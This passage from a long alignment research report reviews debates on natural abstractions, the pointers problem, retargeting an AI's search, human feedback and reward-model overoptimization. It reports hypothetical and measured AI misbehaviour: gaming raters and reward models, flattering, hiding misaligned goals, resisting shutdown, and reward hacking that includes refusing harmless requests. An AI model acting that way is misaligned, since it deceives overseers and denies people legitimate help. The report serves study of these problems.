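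Whether a system has stayed on target also depends on what the target was. Byrnes imagines that people replace their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute. Ev, the imagined designer who stands in for evolution, might be pleased if she wanted creatures that passed on any genetic material, or horrified if she wanted DNA in particular. He says there is no right answer, since either aim would have led her to design the same ancient humans. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI might decide that human wishes are just as incoherent, and wouldn't care about them anyway. Unlike evolution, though, developers do want things, and they can object when a system's behaviour departs from what they meant, provided that they can still correct it.

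### The argument without evolution

Pope concludes that people shouldn't use evolution even as an illustration if its mechanism doesn't apply to AI. The case for treating a system's goal as a free parameter doesn't depend on evolution. A planner's prediction error contains no term for its utility function, whatever process built the planner. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin after ordinary reward training. Soares's explanation of the attractor well rests on the lessons that different training environments share, not on evolution.

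Dropping the analogy would still weaken his argument. It is his only example of a mind with human-level ability whose goals turned out so different from what it was selected for, and the experiments in which networks learned the wrong goals used small, game-playing ones. Without the analogy, there is also less reason to expect a sudden change, particularly if Pope is right about culture.

Pope worries somewhat about AI systems that keep refining their own training data, a process he considers closer to human culture than other ways AI might improve quickly. He says it could create strange feedback loops that lead a system away from values people can accept. He expects the risk to be manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Byrnes would question how long a system's situations will stay similar to the ones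 it was trained on if it is inventing new ones.

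## Whether human values are one of the shared concepts

Natural selection couldn't make early humans want genetic fitness, partly because none of them had the concept. AI developers may be in a better position. If capable learners converge on the concepts people use, an AI might form a concept of human values just by learning to predict the world, and its developers could then try to direct it at that concept.

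Wentworth considered this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020), asking what would happen if AI research continued with more data, more computing power and whatever methods seemed to work in practice. He put the chance that this would produce an aligned system at about 10%, but argued that these odds might be better than those of many more elaborate proposals, including variants of inverse reinforcement learning.

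### A predictor that knows what people want

Wentworth's argument starts with a learner trained only to predict, like a language model before developers turn it into an assistant, and able to predict a great deal about the world. Such a learner must contain human values in some sense, since what people do depends on what they want, but it may not contain them in a form developers can use. A perfect simulation of every particle on Earth would contain human values, but they would be as hard to find there as on Earth itself. Wentworth's argument therefore requires the learner to have a simple representation of human values that other parts of the system can refer to, as a weather model refers to temperature without listing molecules.

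The theory of natural abstractions gives a reason to expect human values to be a shared concept. Knowing that a man badly wants his children to be safe helps to predict which street he will live on, what he will do at a kerb and how he will vote on a speed limit, so it is useful for a predictor to represent that fact as a single item. Values are a more awkward case than objects such as trees, though, because they are properties of people. Wentworth still thought there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictors would represent them simply.

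Next, the developers train the system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, which is often ratings from human judges. If the system already has a simple representation of human values, using it as a proxy for the ratings may be the easiest way to score well. Wentworth gave this step a 10–20% chance of working, assuming the simple representation exists.

Multiplying 70% by 10–20% gives 7–14%, which agrees with his overall figure of about 10%. He halved that figure for the long run. If the approach did work, he thought the result would be close to the best possible case, because people could use the aligned system to design its successor without worrying that small errors would grow from one generation to the next.

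### Why the ratings must be neither too poor nor too good

The final step needs ratings that are good enough to pick out human values but too noisy to reveal how the developers collected them. If the system can work out how the raters decide, it will score higher by predicting their ratings than by pursuing what they were supposed to judge.

Suppose a company trains a system to give medical advice and pays people to mark each answer good or bad. The system could learn to aim at politeness, which agrees with 80% of the marks, or at what is good for the patient, which agrees with 90%. It could also learn to aim at whatever the raters will mark good. That target agrees with 95% of the marks because it accounts for the raters' preference for long answers and their habit of not checking doses.

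One way to model a preference for simple solutions is to assume that the system learns the rule that takes the fewest bits in total. The total includes the bits needed to specify the rule, given the concepts the system already has, and the bits needed to correct its mistakes on each rating. Suppose that three rules have accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% and take 10, 20 and 520 bits to specify, respectively. The third needs so many because the system has to build a model of the raters from scratch. Correcting the rules' mistakes takes about 0.72, 0.47 and 0.29 bits per rating.

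| What the system aims at | Total after 20 ratings | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 24 | 732 | 7,229 |
| The patient's good | 29 | 489 | 4,710 |
| What raters will tick | 526 | 806 | 3,384 |

The system learns the concept of the patient's good when it has between about 40 and about 2,700 ratings. With fewer it learns politeness, and with more it learns to model the raters. The figures are invented and real networks don't add up bits like this, but the trade-off doesn't depend on the exact numbers. An upper limit like this would also fit Wentworth's lower estimate for the long run. Noise can help, because if the raters' mistakes were random, a model of the raters would predict the ratings no better than the patient's good does, and there would be no upper limit.

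A reader of the essay pointed out a serious difficulty. A system that predicts people very well will have a concept of human values, but it will also have concepts of what people say about values, probably a separate one for each of several groups. Because ratings are among the things people say, one of these concepts is likely to match the ratings better than the values themselves do. In the example, the raters' rule then no longer takes 520 bits to specify, because the system learned most of it beforehand. If it takes 30, the patient's good is preferred only between about 40 and 55 ratings.

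Wentworth replied that this was why he expected alignment by default to most likely fail, even if natural abstractions exist. He later said that his estimate of a 10–20% chance of success still felt about right. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* generally agrees with his 10% as a starting point but raises it to about 30% because of later progress in AI.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many different characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. This resembles the last step of Wentworth's argument, since later training would mostly select something the model already has, but it would select a character rather than a concept of human values. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the idea for the sake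 of argument and objects that the training text contains no examples of a real superintelligent AI. A system trained far past human ability would have to extrapolate how its character behaves at that level, and the result might not match what people would want if they thought it over.

### The pointer problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that saying what an AI is supposed to learn is harder than it would be if "human values" named one thing in the world, as "temperature" does. This report has so far used the term as if it did.

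He imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. He would much rather it weren't, but unless the pictures show it, he will rank that world as highly as the others. If a few pictures do show mass graves, in news reports for example, he will rank those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that he prefers genocides that stay out of the news. In that case it has learned to judge worlds by how they look to him, although he wanted it to care about the killing itself.

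The obvious remedy is to have the AI aim at what people value, rather than at their beliefs about it. But Wentworth asks what the AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Ghosts don't exist, yet this person wants them to be happy, which is different from wanting to believe that they are.

He states the difficulty for an idealized person who picks actions by expected utility, much like the planner in the washing-machine case. This person chooses the action a that maximizes

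E_M[ U(Z) | a ]

where M is the person's own model of the world and Z stands for the things in that model that they care about, such as trees, friends and the happiness of strangers. Hardly any of these are raw sensations. The person infers them, so they are latent variables in the sense used for natural latents. The utility function U takes them as inputs, and they exist only within M.

If an AI that wants to help this person uses M, it inherits the person's mistakes and predicts badly. If it uses a better model of its own, Z may not exist in that model, which would leave U undefined. The AI also can't infer U from the person's choices, even if those choices are perfectly rational, because people care about the happiness of strangers they can never affect, and no choice of theirs reveals how much.

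Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because, from the inside, the latent variables feel as if they point to real things. Some do, such as trees, which form a pattern that even an alien with a very different mind could notice. If the things people care about are natural latents, an AI with a better model will have them too, and can apply U to its own version of them. If they are more like ghosts, even a very intelligent AI will find nothing real for the variables to point to. In 2020 Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, and thought the pointers were the difficult part, not the values.

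### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky part

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from human concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this belief accounts for most of the difference between their views. He calls it a delta, meaning a small change to one person's model of the world that, once its consequences are followed through, turns it into the other person's model.

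Wentworth considers what would follow if natural abstraction failed badly, so that nobody could translate human concepts faithfully into the terms an AI thinks in. Developers then couldn't give the AI human values, or even get it to do what they mean, because it would have no accurate version of what their words mean. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace people with something that fits that version and uses fewer resources. Researchers who examined its internals would find only loose correlations with human concepts. The AI would know all this, so it would expect its goals to differ from its makers' and would have a reason to hide them. Wentworth says a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right about this at about 10–20%. Otherwise, he thinks, most human concepts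 translate well enough, and many approaches to alignment become possible.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments, taking a less sweeping position than the line in *AGI Ruin*. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects human and AI concepts to match less well when they concern actions and what one can do with things, and much less well when they are what he calls reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, whether a physics textbook is "easy to understand" depends partly on what the reader finds an effort. An AI that never experiences effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, though he adds that this particular concept may be general enough to have a match. He considers human values and corrigibility both heavily reflective.

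The formal results suggest that temperature and trees can be natural latents, but human values might still not be. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from pictures of objects and captions describing them, where Yudkowsky also expects some agreement.

One of two lines of reply under Wentworth's essay is that an AI with wholly alien concepts couldn't read human books or equations, and would have to redo centuries of experiment before it became dangerous. That counts against a complete failure of translation, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require one. An AI could learn physics from textbooks and still have no equivalent of "easy to understand".

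The other reply is more to the point. A reflective concept is still a fact about people, and a system that predicts people has to get such facts right. Someone predicting the mistakes pupils will make in a maths problem does better if they know the correct answer. Similarly, a system predicting what people will say when they struggle to explain their values does better if it has a clear version of what they are trying to express. A person who has never been seasick can still know who will be, and an AI could know what exhausts people without ever getting tired. The commenter who makes this point adds that he sees little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the human values it represents.

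This seems right about ordinary human values, which show up in behaviour every day. It is less convincing about how people's values would change if they knew far more than they do now. There is no data on those changes, and they may depend on details of the human mind. A critic of Wentworth's latest plan argues similarly. Developers would have to direct an AI at what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. The critic doubts that an AI would form a simple concept of this without being taught it, or that developers would know how to direct the AI at that concept if it did.

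Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably direct an AI at a target its builders choose, even one that translates well into the AI's concepts. He guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about this. Wentworth replied that it wasn't, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, which he said is why he is much less optimistic than Pope. Both think training alone will probably fail, but they differ over whether the AI contains anything suitable for a better method to use.

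### Convergence on concepts that are not ours

Learners could also converge on the same concepts as one another, but not on human ones. Neither Wentworth's optimistic view nor the line in *AGI Ruin* covers this possibility. One participant in the 2024 discussion expects very powerful AIs to model the world in ways that are similar to one another but different from the human way.

The history of medicine suggests how this might happen. For centuries doctors regarded dropsy, a swelling of the body with fluid, as a disease. Modern doctors regard the swelling as a sign of something else, often failure of the heart, liver or kidneys. Researchers anywhere who studied the body closely enough would presumably arrive at much the same account, which would not include dropsy as a disease. The concept was useful to people who couldn't look inside the body, and better knowledge replaced it.

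An eighteenth-century doctor might instruct a modern medical AI to rid the world of dropsy, the swelling caused by excess fluid. The AI would understand what he meant, but it would have to decide whether to treat a failing heart that has not yet caused any swelling, and whether drugs that drain the fluid without improving the heart count as a success. The doctor's concept doesn't settle either question. An AI that knew much more than people do might find that "consent" or "wellbeing" left similar questions open.

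On this view, convergence helps with capabilities but does little for alignment. The AIs share the concepts that work best for prediction, so skills built on those concepts carry over, but the AIs represent what people care about only as a fact about how people talk. The example also suggests that human values needn't be lost entirely, since a good modern doctor could guess what the old one was trying to do and would treat the heart.

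It is hard to say how often better concepts replace human ones instead of refining them. The comparisons between language models and vision models don't settle this, because they don't measure how far either model's concepts are from human ones.

### Good enough to predict, good enough to optimize

An AI's concepts have to match human ones more closely when it uses them to search for the best option than when it only predicts human opinions, because a wider search is more likely to find the concepts' mistakes. Suppose a hospital's planning system has a concept of a good treatment plan that agrees with the doctors on 999 plans in every 1,000, but gives the remaining one, a bad plan, a very high score. The system predicts the doctors' opinions very well. If it picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans, there is only about a 1% chance that the 10 include a misjudged one. If it searches 10,000 plans,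 the chance is above 99.99%, and a misjudged plan will get the highest score.

Wentworth has this sort of failure in mind when he writes that people die once an AI with badly translated concepts applies enough optimization pressure. Good answers to moral questions do little to reassure Soares for the same reason, since answering questions is a test of prediction.

In a late 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods produce AIs with a messy mix of strange drives. Carlsmith isn't sure that they do, because a language model has to learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before anyone trains its behaviour. He grants that a model can understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks that learning them early makes it more likely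 that its motives will form around them.

Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about alignment tend to count only the bad cases. They treated the erratic behavior of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot persona, in 2023 as evidence that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the rarity of such behavior since then as evidence that it is easy. This is a fair point about the evidence, although Soares and Yudkowsky would answer that neither kind of case is a test of a system that has taken the turn they describe.

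Even so, Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI motives will prove alien, and he spends most of his essay on how bad that would be. He accepts that if an AI cares about long-term outcomes, has slightly wrong values and optimizes for them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He argues that developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely instead of such an AI, and that this goal tolerates many more errors.

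An AI that aimed to maximize instruction-following over the coming years would resist shutdown, because it can't follow instructions while it is off. Carlsmith instead wants an AI that checks only whether its current action follows its instructions, so it would shut down when told to. To do this, the AI has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, but it doesn't need human concepts. He compares it to an image classifier. A slightly altered photograph that would fool no person can make a classifier misidentify an object, but classifiers are still reliable enough for a lot of practical work.

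But people will also want AIs that pursue long-term results when told to, and such an AI will look for plans that satisfy its restraints on a technicality. If it has learned not to lie, it may find a way to gain power without quite lying. The hospital example therefore also applies to the AI's concept of obedience, because a system that searches thousands of plans for an obedient one may find one that only seems obedient. Carlsmith's partial remedy is to keep dangerous options out of the AI's reach, which in the example means giving it 10 plans to choose from instead of 10,000. That should work better for moderately capable systems, which he mainly has in mind and hopes can help make their successors safe. He still thinks that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives would be extremely dangerous.

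### From having the concept to having the goal

Even if Wentworth is right that a powerful AI contains a clear and simple concept of what people value, the AI need not pursue what the concept describes, just as people who understand genetic fitness need not want it. Soares made this point about Wentworth's programme in 2022, saying that after finding the right concept inside the AI, somebody still has to make the AI pursue it. But in his 2023 review he said that he had independently arrived at much the same hope as Wentworth, and that recognizing shared concepts might make an AI's mind far less alien to the people studying it.

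In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search* (2022), usually known by its subtitle, Wentworth proposes aligning an AI by directing its search process at a concept it has already learned. He assumes that a powerful AI will develop an internal concept of something worth aiming at, and a general search process that can work towards any target, much as a satnav can find a route to any destination. Developers would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, to find the concept and the search process, and would then set the concept as the search's target.

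If this worked, the record of the AI's behaviour in training would matter less. The washing-machine company could read and set its system's goal directly instead of inferring it from good service.

Wentworth doesn't claim that the plan is ready for a superintelligence, because he says a target that is only nearly right would lead to irrecoverable failure. Developers would have to choose the target, probably build it from the AI's own concepts, and keep resetting it as training continues. He suspects that the user's intentions will be easier to express in those concepts than human values are. This partly fits Yudkowsky's ranking of concepts, though an intention is itself a fact about someone's mind.

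Each of Wentworth's two assumptions could fail. One doubt is whether a search process would still work well if given a new goal. The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves quickly because it also relies on rules of thumb about which positions tend to win. Someone could easily change its goal to finishing with as many pawns as possible, but the rules of thumb would then be useless, and it would play the new game badly. Wentworth answers that a capable system can generate its own rules of thumb. For example, anyone in a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide, wherever the exit is. He adds that people take on new jobs with new aims all the time.

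He also suggests that if powerful AIs have no such search process, they may not be very dangerous. But a system whose goals are a tangle of habits might still be dangerous, and nobody could retarget it by changing one entry.

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still proposes to understand abstraction, look through an AI's concepts for a good target and retarget the search. It describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold so far, but acknowledges that they specify which information a learner should keep and reveal much less about the form in which the learner keeps it. Developers need to know the form to find a concept in a network. Wentworth says the question of form is wide open and that his group is still looking for the next foothold.

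Both sides can appeal to convergence. Picking one concept from a list of a million takes about 20 bits of information. If a capable AI already has an accurate concept of what people value, its developers need to supply only something like those 20 bits to pick it out, far less than the knowledge that went into the concepts themselves. But training the AI to predict better doesn't supply those bits, because it improves every concept without selecting any of them as a goal. As the AI understands people better, it also gains more concepts that are close to what people value but not the same, such as what they say they want, what they will approve of and what they can be persuaded to accept.

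## Whether human feedback corrects goals as the world corrects beliefs

Developers mostly try to select the right concept through human feedback. People compare or score a system's outputs, and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. This puts outside pressure on the system's goals, much as experiments put pressure on beliefs, and some researchers think it could keep those goals close to what developers intend.

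Ramana Kumar's 2022 list of arguments includes a version of this reply. Developers care a great deal about preventing deceptive or harmful behaviour, even when it threatens nobody's survival, so they put enormous effort into data that shows a model how to behave. As AI systems improve, they can help produce more of this data. According to the argument, there would eventually be enough of it, with enough variety, to constrain even a system that outperforms people.

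A commenter under the list answered that correction comes only from the loss function, which doesn't capture what people want. Suppose a system wrongly believes that a bolt can hold ten tonnes. The bolt snaps at six, whatever anyone expected. Now suppose a system tends to reassure people whose symptoms ought to worry them, and the raters, who aren't doctors, like the reassurance. Training then strengthens the tendency, because the raters' mistake has become part of the training signal. (Language models also pick up false beliefs from mistaken text, but an experiment can expose those later.) Bushnaq adds that pressure from people can stop. If supervision ends or the system evades it, any remaining mismatch between its goals and the intended ones will tend to stay.

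Kumar's list also includes the argument that alignment needs only a pointer to what a model has already learned. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost millions of dollars, while adapting it to summarize text cost thousands. A few thousand human judgements were enough to direct abilities that had taken billions of words to learn. This is good evidence that people can redirect a capable model cheaply. But the same judgements could produce either a model that aims at accurate summaries or one that aims at summaries the raters will accept, and the low cost doesn't show which of these the developers got.

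### Millidge's case that judging is easier than doing

A paper on training language models with human feedback contained an offhand conjecture that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. This prompted Beren Millidge's 2024 essay. Millidge thought that if the conjecture held widely, the usual slogan that capabilities generalize further than alignment was backwards, and he gave five reasons to believe it.

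A reward model is often a single small layer added to a large language model, and developers have rarely needed to put serious effort into training it. Millidge also finds language models' ethical judgements not obviously worse than those of humans. But the added layer can be small because most of the processing needed to understand the text happens in the language model. Its size shows that the judgement is easy to read from that model, which supports the argument about pointers, but not that the judgement will be reliable in unfamiliar cases. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on inputs unlike that data.

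Millidge also argues that a system judging outcomes will generally do fine if it assumes an outcome is bad whenever it isn't sure how good it would be. An agent trying to get something done can't be so cautious, because it has to try things to learn whether they work. Under this rule, the washing-machine system would give a low score to typing in top marks, since nobody had ever rated that option.

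The rule works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty. One method is to train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this helps. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it. We shouldn't expect them to eliminate it, because if the raters consistently liked long answers, every model in the ensemble will have learned to score long answers highly, and the models will agree even when a long answer is wrong.

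Millidge's next reason is that checking is generally easier than producing. Verifying a proof takes far less work than finding one, and most people can tell whether an imagined situation would be good without knowing how to bring it about. But judging is much harder when the judge can't see the outcome. In the late 1950s doctors gave pregnant women thalidomide for morning sickness, and the drug severely damaged the limbs of thousands of babies. Any of those doctors could have immediately recognized that outcome as bad, but they misjudged the prescription because they didn't foresee it. Raters are mostly in the same position. They see an answer, a plan or a piece of code, whose consequences come later or never come to their attention. To judge these well, they need to be able to predict the consequences, which is a capability.

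Millidge's next reason is that almost all human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking bad situations for good ones. His last is that many more people criticize outcomes than can produce better ones. But not knowing what you want looks like a failure of judgement, at least in part. If people often don't know what they want, their ratings will often be a poor guide.

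He also observes that young children, even in situations new to them, know what they want and when things have gone wrong well before they can do much about it. This is true, and it suggests that a mind can acquire stable values early and easily. But these are the child's values, not necessarily her parents'. A toddler who wants all the biscuits judges the situation well by her own standards, and a parent who wants her to share still has to teach her to.

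All five reasons bear on whether a system can understand or assess what people value. Millidge concludes that AI systems are unlikely to lose the ability to understand human values as they grow more capable. Soares and Yudkowsky also expect capable systems to understand human values, but they predict that the systems won't care about them. Four of the reasons don't address that prediction. The one about children does concern being moved by values, but it gives no reason to expect the intended values.

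The gap closes for one kind of system, a planner that uses the reward model as its utility function. Such a system pursues whatever the reward model favours, so a reward model that generalizes well would give it a goal that generalizes well. Millidge calls this part trivial for an agent that plans with an explicit model of the world, but he says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an agent that act without such planning. He also warns that a reward model may have weaknesses that a system could find by optimizing directly against it without restraint. The risk is greater when the system is much more powerful than the reward model, which he describes as typical of current systems.

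### Measuring what happens when a system optimizes against its judge

Researchers can measure this weakness if they know the true quality of an answer. Human ratings are too expensive to collect in the numbers needed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score of its answers changed.

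In the simplest procedure, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. As n grew, the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Reinforcement learning against the proxy gave the same pattern. For best-of-n the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original model's. It measures how far the optimization has moved the model. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy, and on the whole larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

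Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25, with scores in standard deviations of the gold score. Picking the best of 150 answers by proxy score then gains 1 over a random answer, which is the largest gain possible with this proxy. Picking the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75, and if the formula held that far, picking the best of 24 million would gain nothing. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

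Millidge thought the danger would be greater where the optimizing system is much more powerful than its judge. In a side experiment, Gao and colleagues optimized language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy, and the gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimization for both. This compares only two sizes, but it doesn't support him on that point. In another side experiment, Gao and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is one kind of restraint Millidge may have had in mind. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although they thought the result might depend on their settings.

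#### Why the score falls

Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, an answer that scores 4 points above the mean on the proxy is then 2 points above the mean in true quality. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so the curve would never turn down.

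Since the measured curve did turn down, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise follows some other distribution or something else is wrong with the proxy. For example, if a few answers had enormous random errors, the highest scores would mostly reflect those errors rather than quality. The proxy's errors may also be related to the kind of answer that optimization finds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made even while optimization concentrates on answers the model scores far too high. The hospital planner that searched 10,000 treatment plans failed this way.

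Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so more optimization does no harm. The paper also describes a study in which a change to a model's prompt raised a measure called rationale alignment from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned to mimic the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

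#### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of human data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could deliver. It grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is extremely slow growth. The trend survived when they made the labels noisy enough to flip about a third of them. (The plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of their tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the slowness.)

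They also proved a limit in a simplified model where the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. When p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ and 300,000 allow at most 5.2σ. Raising the limit to 7.6σ would take about a trillion comparisons. The practical advice is to increase K only as fast as the logarithm of M, since increasing it faster risks optimizing errors in the proxy.

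The simplified model understates how much human feedback can teach, because it assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. But growth was also slow in the experiments, where real reward models could generalize from one answer to another. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on human preferences, which are probably less consistent than a gold model's.

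Other recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond these set-ups. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run with a 2-billion-parameter model in which the proxy reward kept rising while the score from a more trustworthy judge fell, and the rate of reward hacking reached 42.6%. The behaviors it describes include refusing harmless requests and reusing one high-scoring template whatever the input.

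Training on human feedback corrects a system up to a point, after which further training makes it worse. Collecting more feedback moves that point outward, but slowly. I find nothing comparable when the world corrects a belief about bolts, since further testing only makes the belief more accurate.

### Whether each training step teaches an aim along with the skill

Soares considers a related objection, which he attributes to an imagined version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar. The objection is that every training step that makes a system better at a task also teaches it what the task is for. Capabilities and goals should therefore generalize together, so a system that has learned to help in many situations should still want to help in a new one.

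Soares's picture of the attractor well suggests that training steps on very different tasks push a system toward the same skills, but toward the same goal only as far as the people scoring its answers agree. Suppose a rater rewards a fluent answer that flatters her. That step teaches the system both to write fluently and to flatter. The system becomes a better writer even though the rating was a mistake, but what it learns about its goal is only as good as the rating. Hebbar's premise can therefore be true without giving the intended result.

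Bushnaq goes further, arguing that the intended goal may not get the best score. Human-like scruples would slow a model down somewhat, and he thinks a truly aligned model probably also wouldn't tell the graders everything they most wanted to hear. It would differ in countless small ways from what the graders expect of a well-behaved model, and each difference would lower its score. If he is right, the trainers are selecting for the wrong thing even on the training data, before any distribution shift.

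The overoptimization experiments give this some support. Past the peak, the answers with the highest proxy scores were worse than answers with lower scores. But before the peak, higher-scoring answers were also better, and Bushnaq doesn't measure where ordinary training stops. Training also changes one model a little at a time rather than searching every possible model for the one with the lowest loss, so a model with good motives might survive if its score was only slightly worse. In an earlier draft of his example, Bushnaq supposed that worrying about the graders' opinion made the model take 0.03% more steps. Experiments would be needed to find out whether training can detect a difference that small, and whether it would remove the good motive or only the worrying.

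### Who notices when the feedback is wrong

Human approval may be a poor feedback signal, but developers can watch for its failures, fix them and try again. In a comment under Kumar's list, Wentworth objects that whatever developers use to notice failures is the real feedback signal, because it controls the whole process of building and rebuilding the system. He argues that this signal is flawed too, because people often can't tell when or where a problem occurred, even in hindsight.

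In the washing-machine case, the company might replace the survey with visits by inspectors. The visits would catch a system that typed in top marks, but not one that had learned which houses the inspectors visit. To catch that, somebody would have to check the inspectors, and the company would then be relying on that check. Wentworth concludes that aligning a powerful optimizer must rest on something fundamentally different from a feedback signal, though he adds that this doesn't prove alignment is impossible.

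Alex Turner strongly disagreed. He thought Wentworth was treating feedback as something that a system tries to maximize and that must therefore be safe to maximize. Turner thinks feedback is meant to change how the system thinks. If an AI says it hates dogs and then denies having said so, a penalty for the lie weakens the patterns of thought that produced the denial and strengthens others that would have produced an honest answer. The AI might learn to be honest where a person would lie, or it might learn something quite alien, but either way it needn't come to want high scores. On this account, a flawed signal could still produce a good system if it strengthened the right patterns.

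Kumar objected to Turner that if training succeeds in selecting minds that score well, it should produce a mind that pursues high scores. Turner answered that people are a counterexample, because their brains learn from reward but people don't generally make reward their aim.

Another exchange was about what it would mean for a reward to capture what somebody wants. One participant proposed tic-tac-toe, with a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. Turner objected that a program could get a perfect score without playing, by setting its own reward to 1 or repeatedly showing itself a winning board. By this strict standard, nobody has aligned a tic-tac-toe program, but this doesn't worry people in practice. He concluded that people should stop asking for a reward that is safe to maximize and instead ask which habits of thought a given reward will build.

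That is a good reason not to assume that a system will seek reward, but it is less helpful to developers who need to know which habits they have built. The two complaints systems got identical rewards, although one has the goal of satisfying customers and the other has the goal of getting high marks. Turner is asking about this kind of difference.

Wentworth replied that he hadn't meant the reward signal. If developers use rewards only to shape what happens inside the AI, his argument applies to whatever they ultimately look at to decide whether the shaping has worked.

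#### Better judges

Another commenter thought people could make the judging more reliable. In one proposal, called debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In another, recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AIs. Improvements in AI would then strengthen the judges as well as the systems that might fool them. A third proposal is to model how an AI's behaviour would change people's preferences, and have the AI aim for the feedback they would have given without that change.

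Wentworth answered that someone still has to decide whether the assistants are helping, which also depends on human feedback. For the approach to work, he says, helping people avoid being fooled would have to be easier than fooling them in nearly every case, because a hostile optimizer would target the exceptions. He also cites decades of psychological research showing that what people say they want, what they want in hindsight, how happy they report being at the time and what they choose don't agree with one another, and that all of these change over time.

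The commenter granted the inconsistency but suspected that it mostly affects borderline cases, where mistakes wouldn't be catastrophic. People reliably say that they don't want to be killed. This seems right, and it means that feedback can meet a lower standard if the aim is only to avoid disaster. But as the commenter says, the argument depends on people understanding the main considerations about the plan they are judging. The doctors who prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women clearly didn't want to harm babies, but they didn't know that the drug caused birth defects.

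#### What Wentworth and Turner agreed

After talking with Wentworth in person, Turner reported agreeing that developers can't solve alignment by treating an AI's thinking as a black box and checking whether it does good things. He also agreed that they can't solve it by training one agent after another and adjusting the method according to how aligned each one seems, unless they have a substantial theory for interpreting what they see. Turner considered this claim substantially different from Wentworth's original comment, which he still thought was a poor way to express it.

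The agreement counts against the simplest form of the reply that human feedback corrects a model's goals, in which developers gather more ratings, see the behaviour improve and infer that the goals have improved too. It does not rule out that feedback guided by an understanding of how training changes a network could correct goals, but settling that would take experiments on trained models.

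## Experiments on how values spread in language models

Researchers have trained many language models on good or bad conduct and checked what else changed. Their results bear on two questions that are easy to confuse: whether training on conduct in one field changes a model's conduct in others, and, if so, whether the value that spreads is the one the trainers intended.

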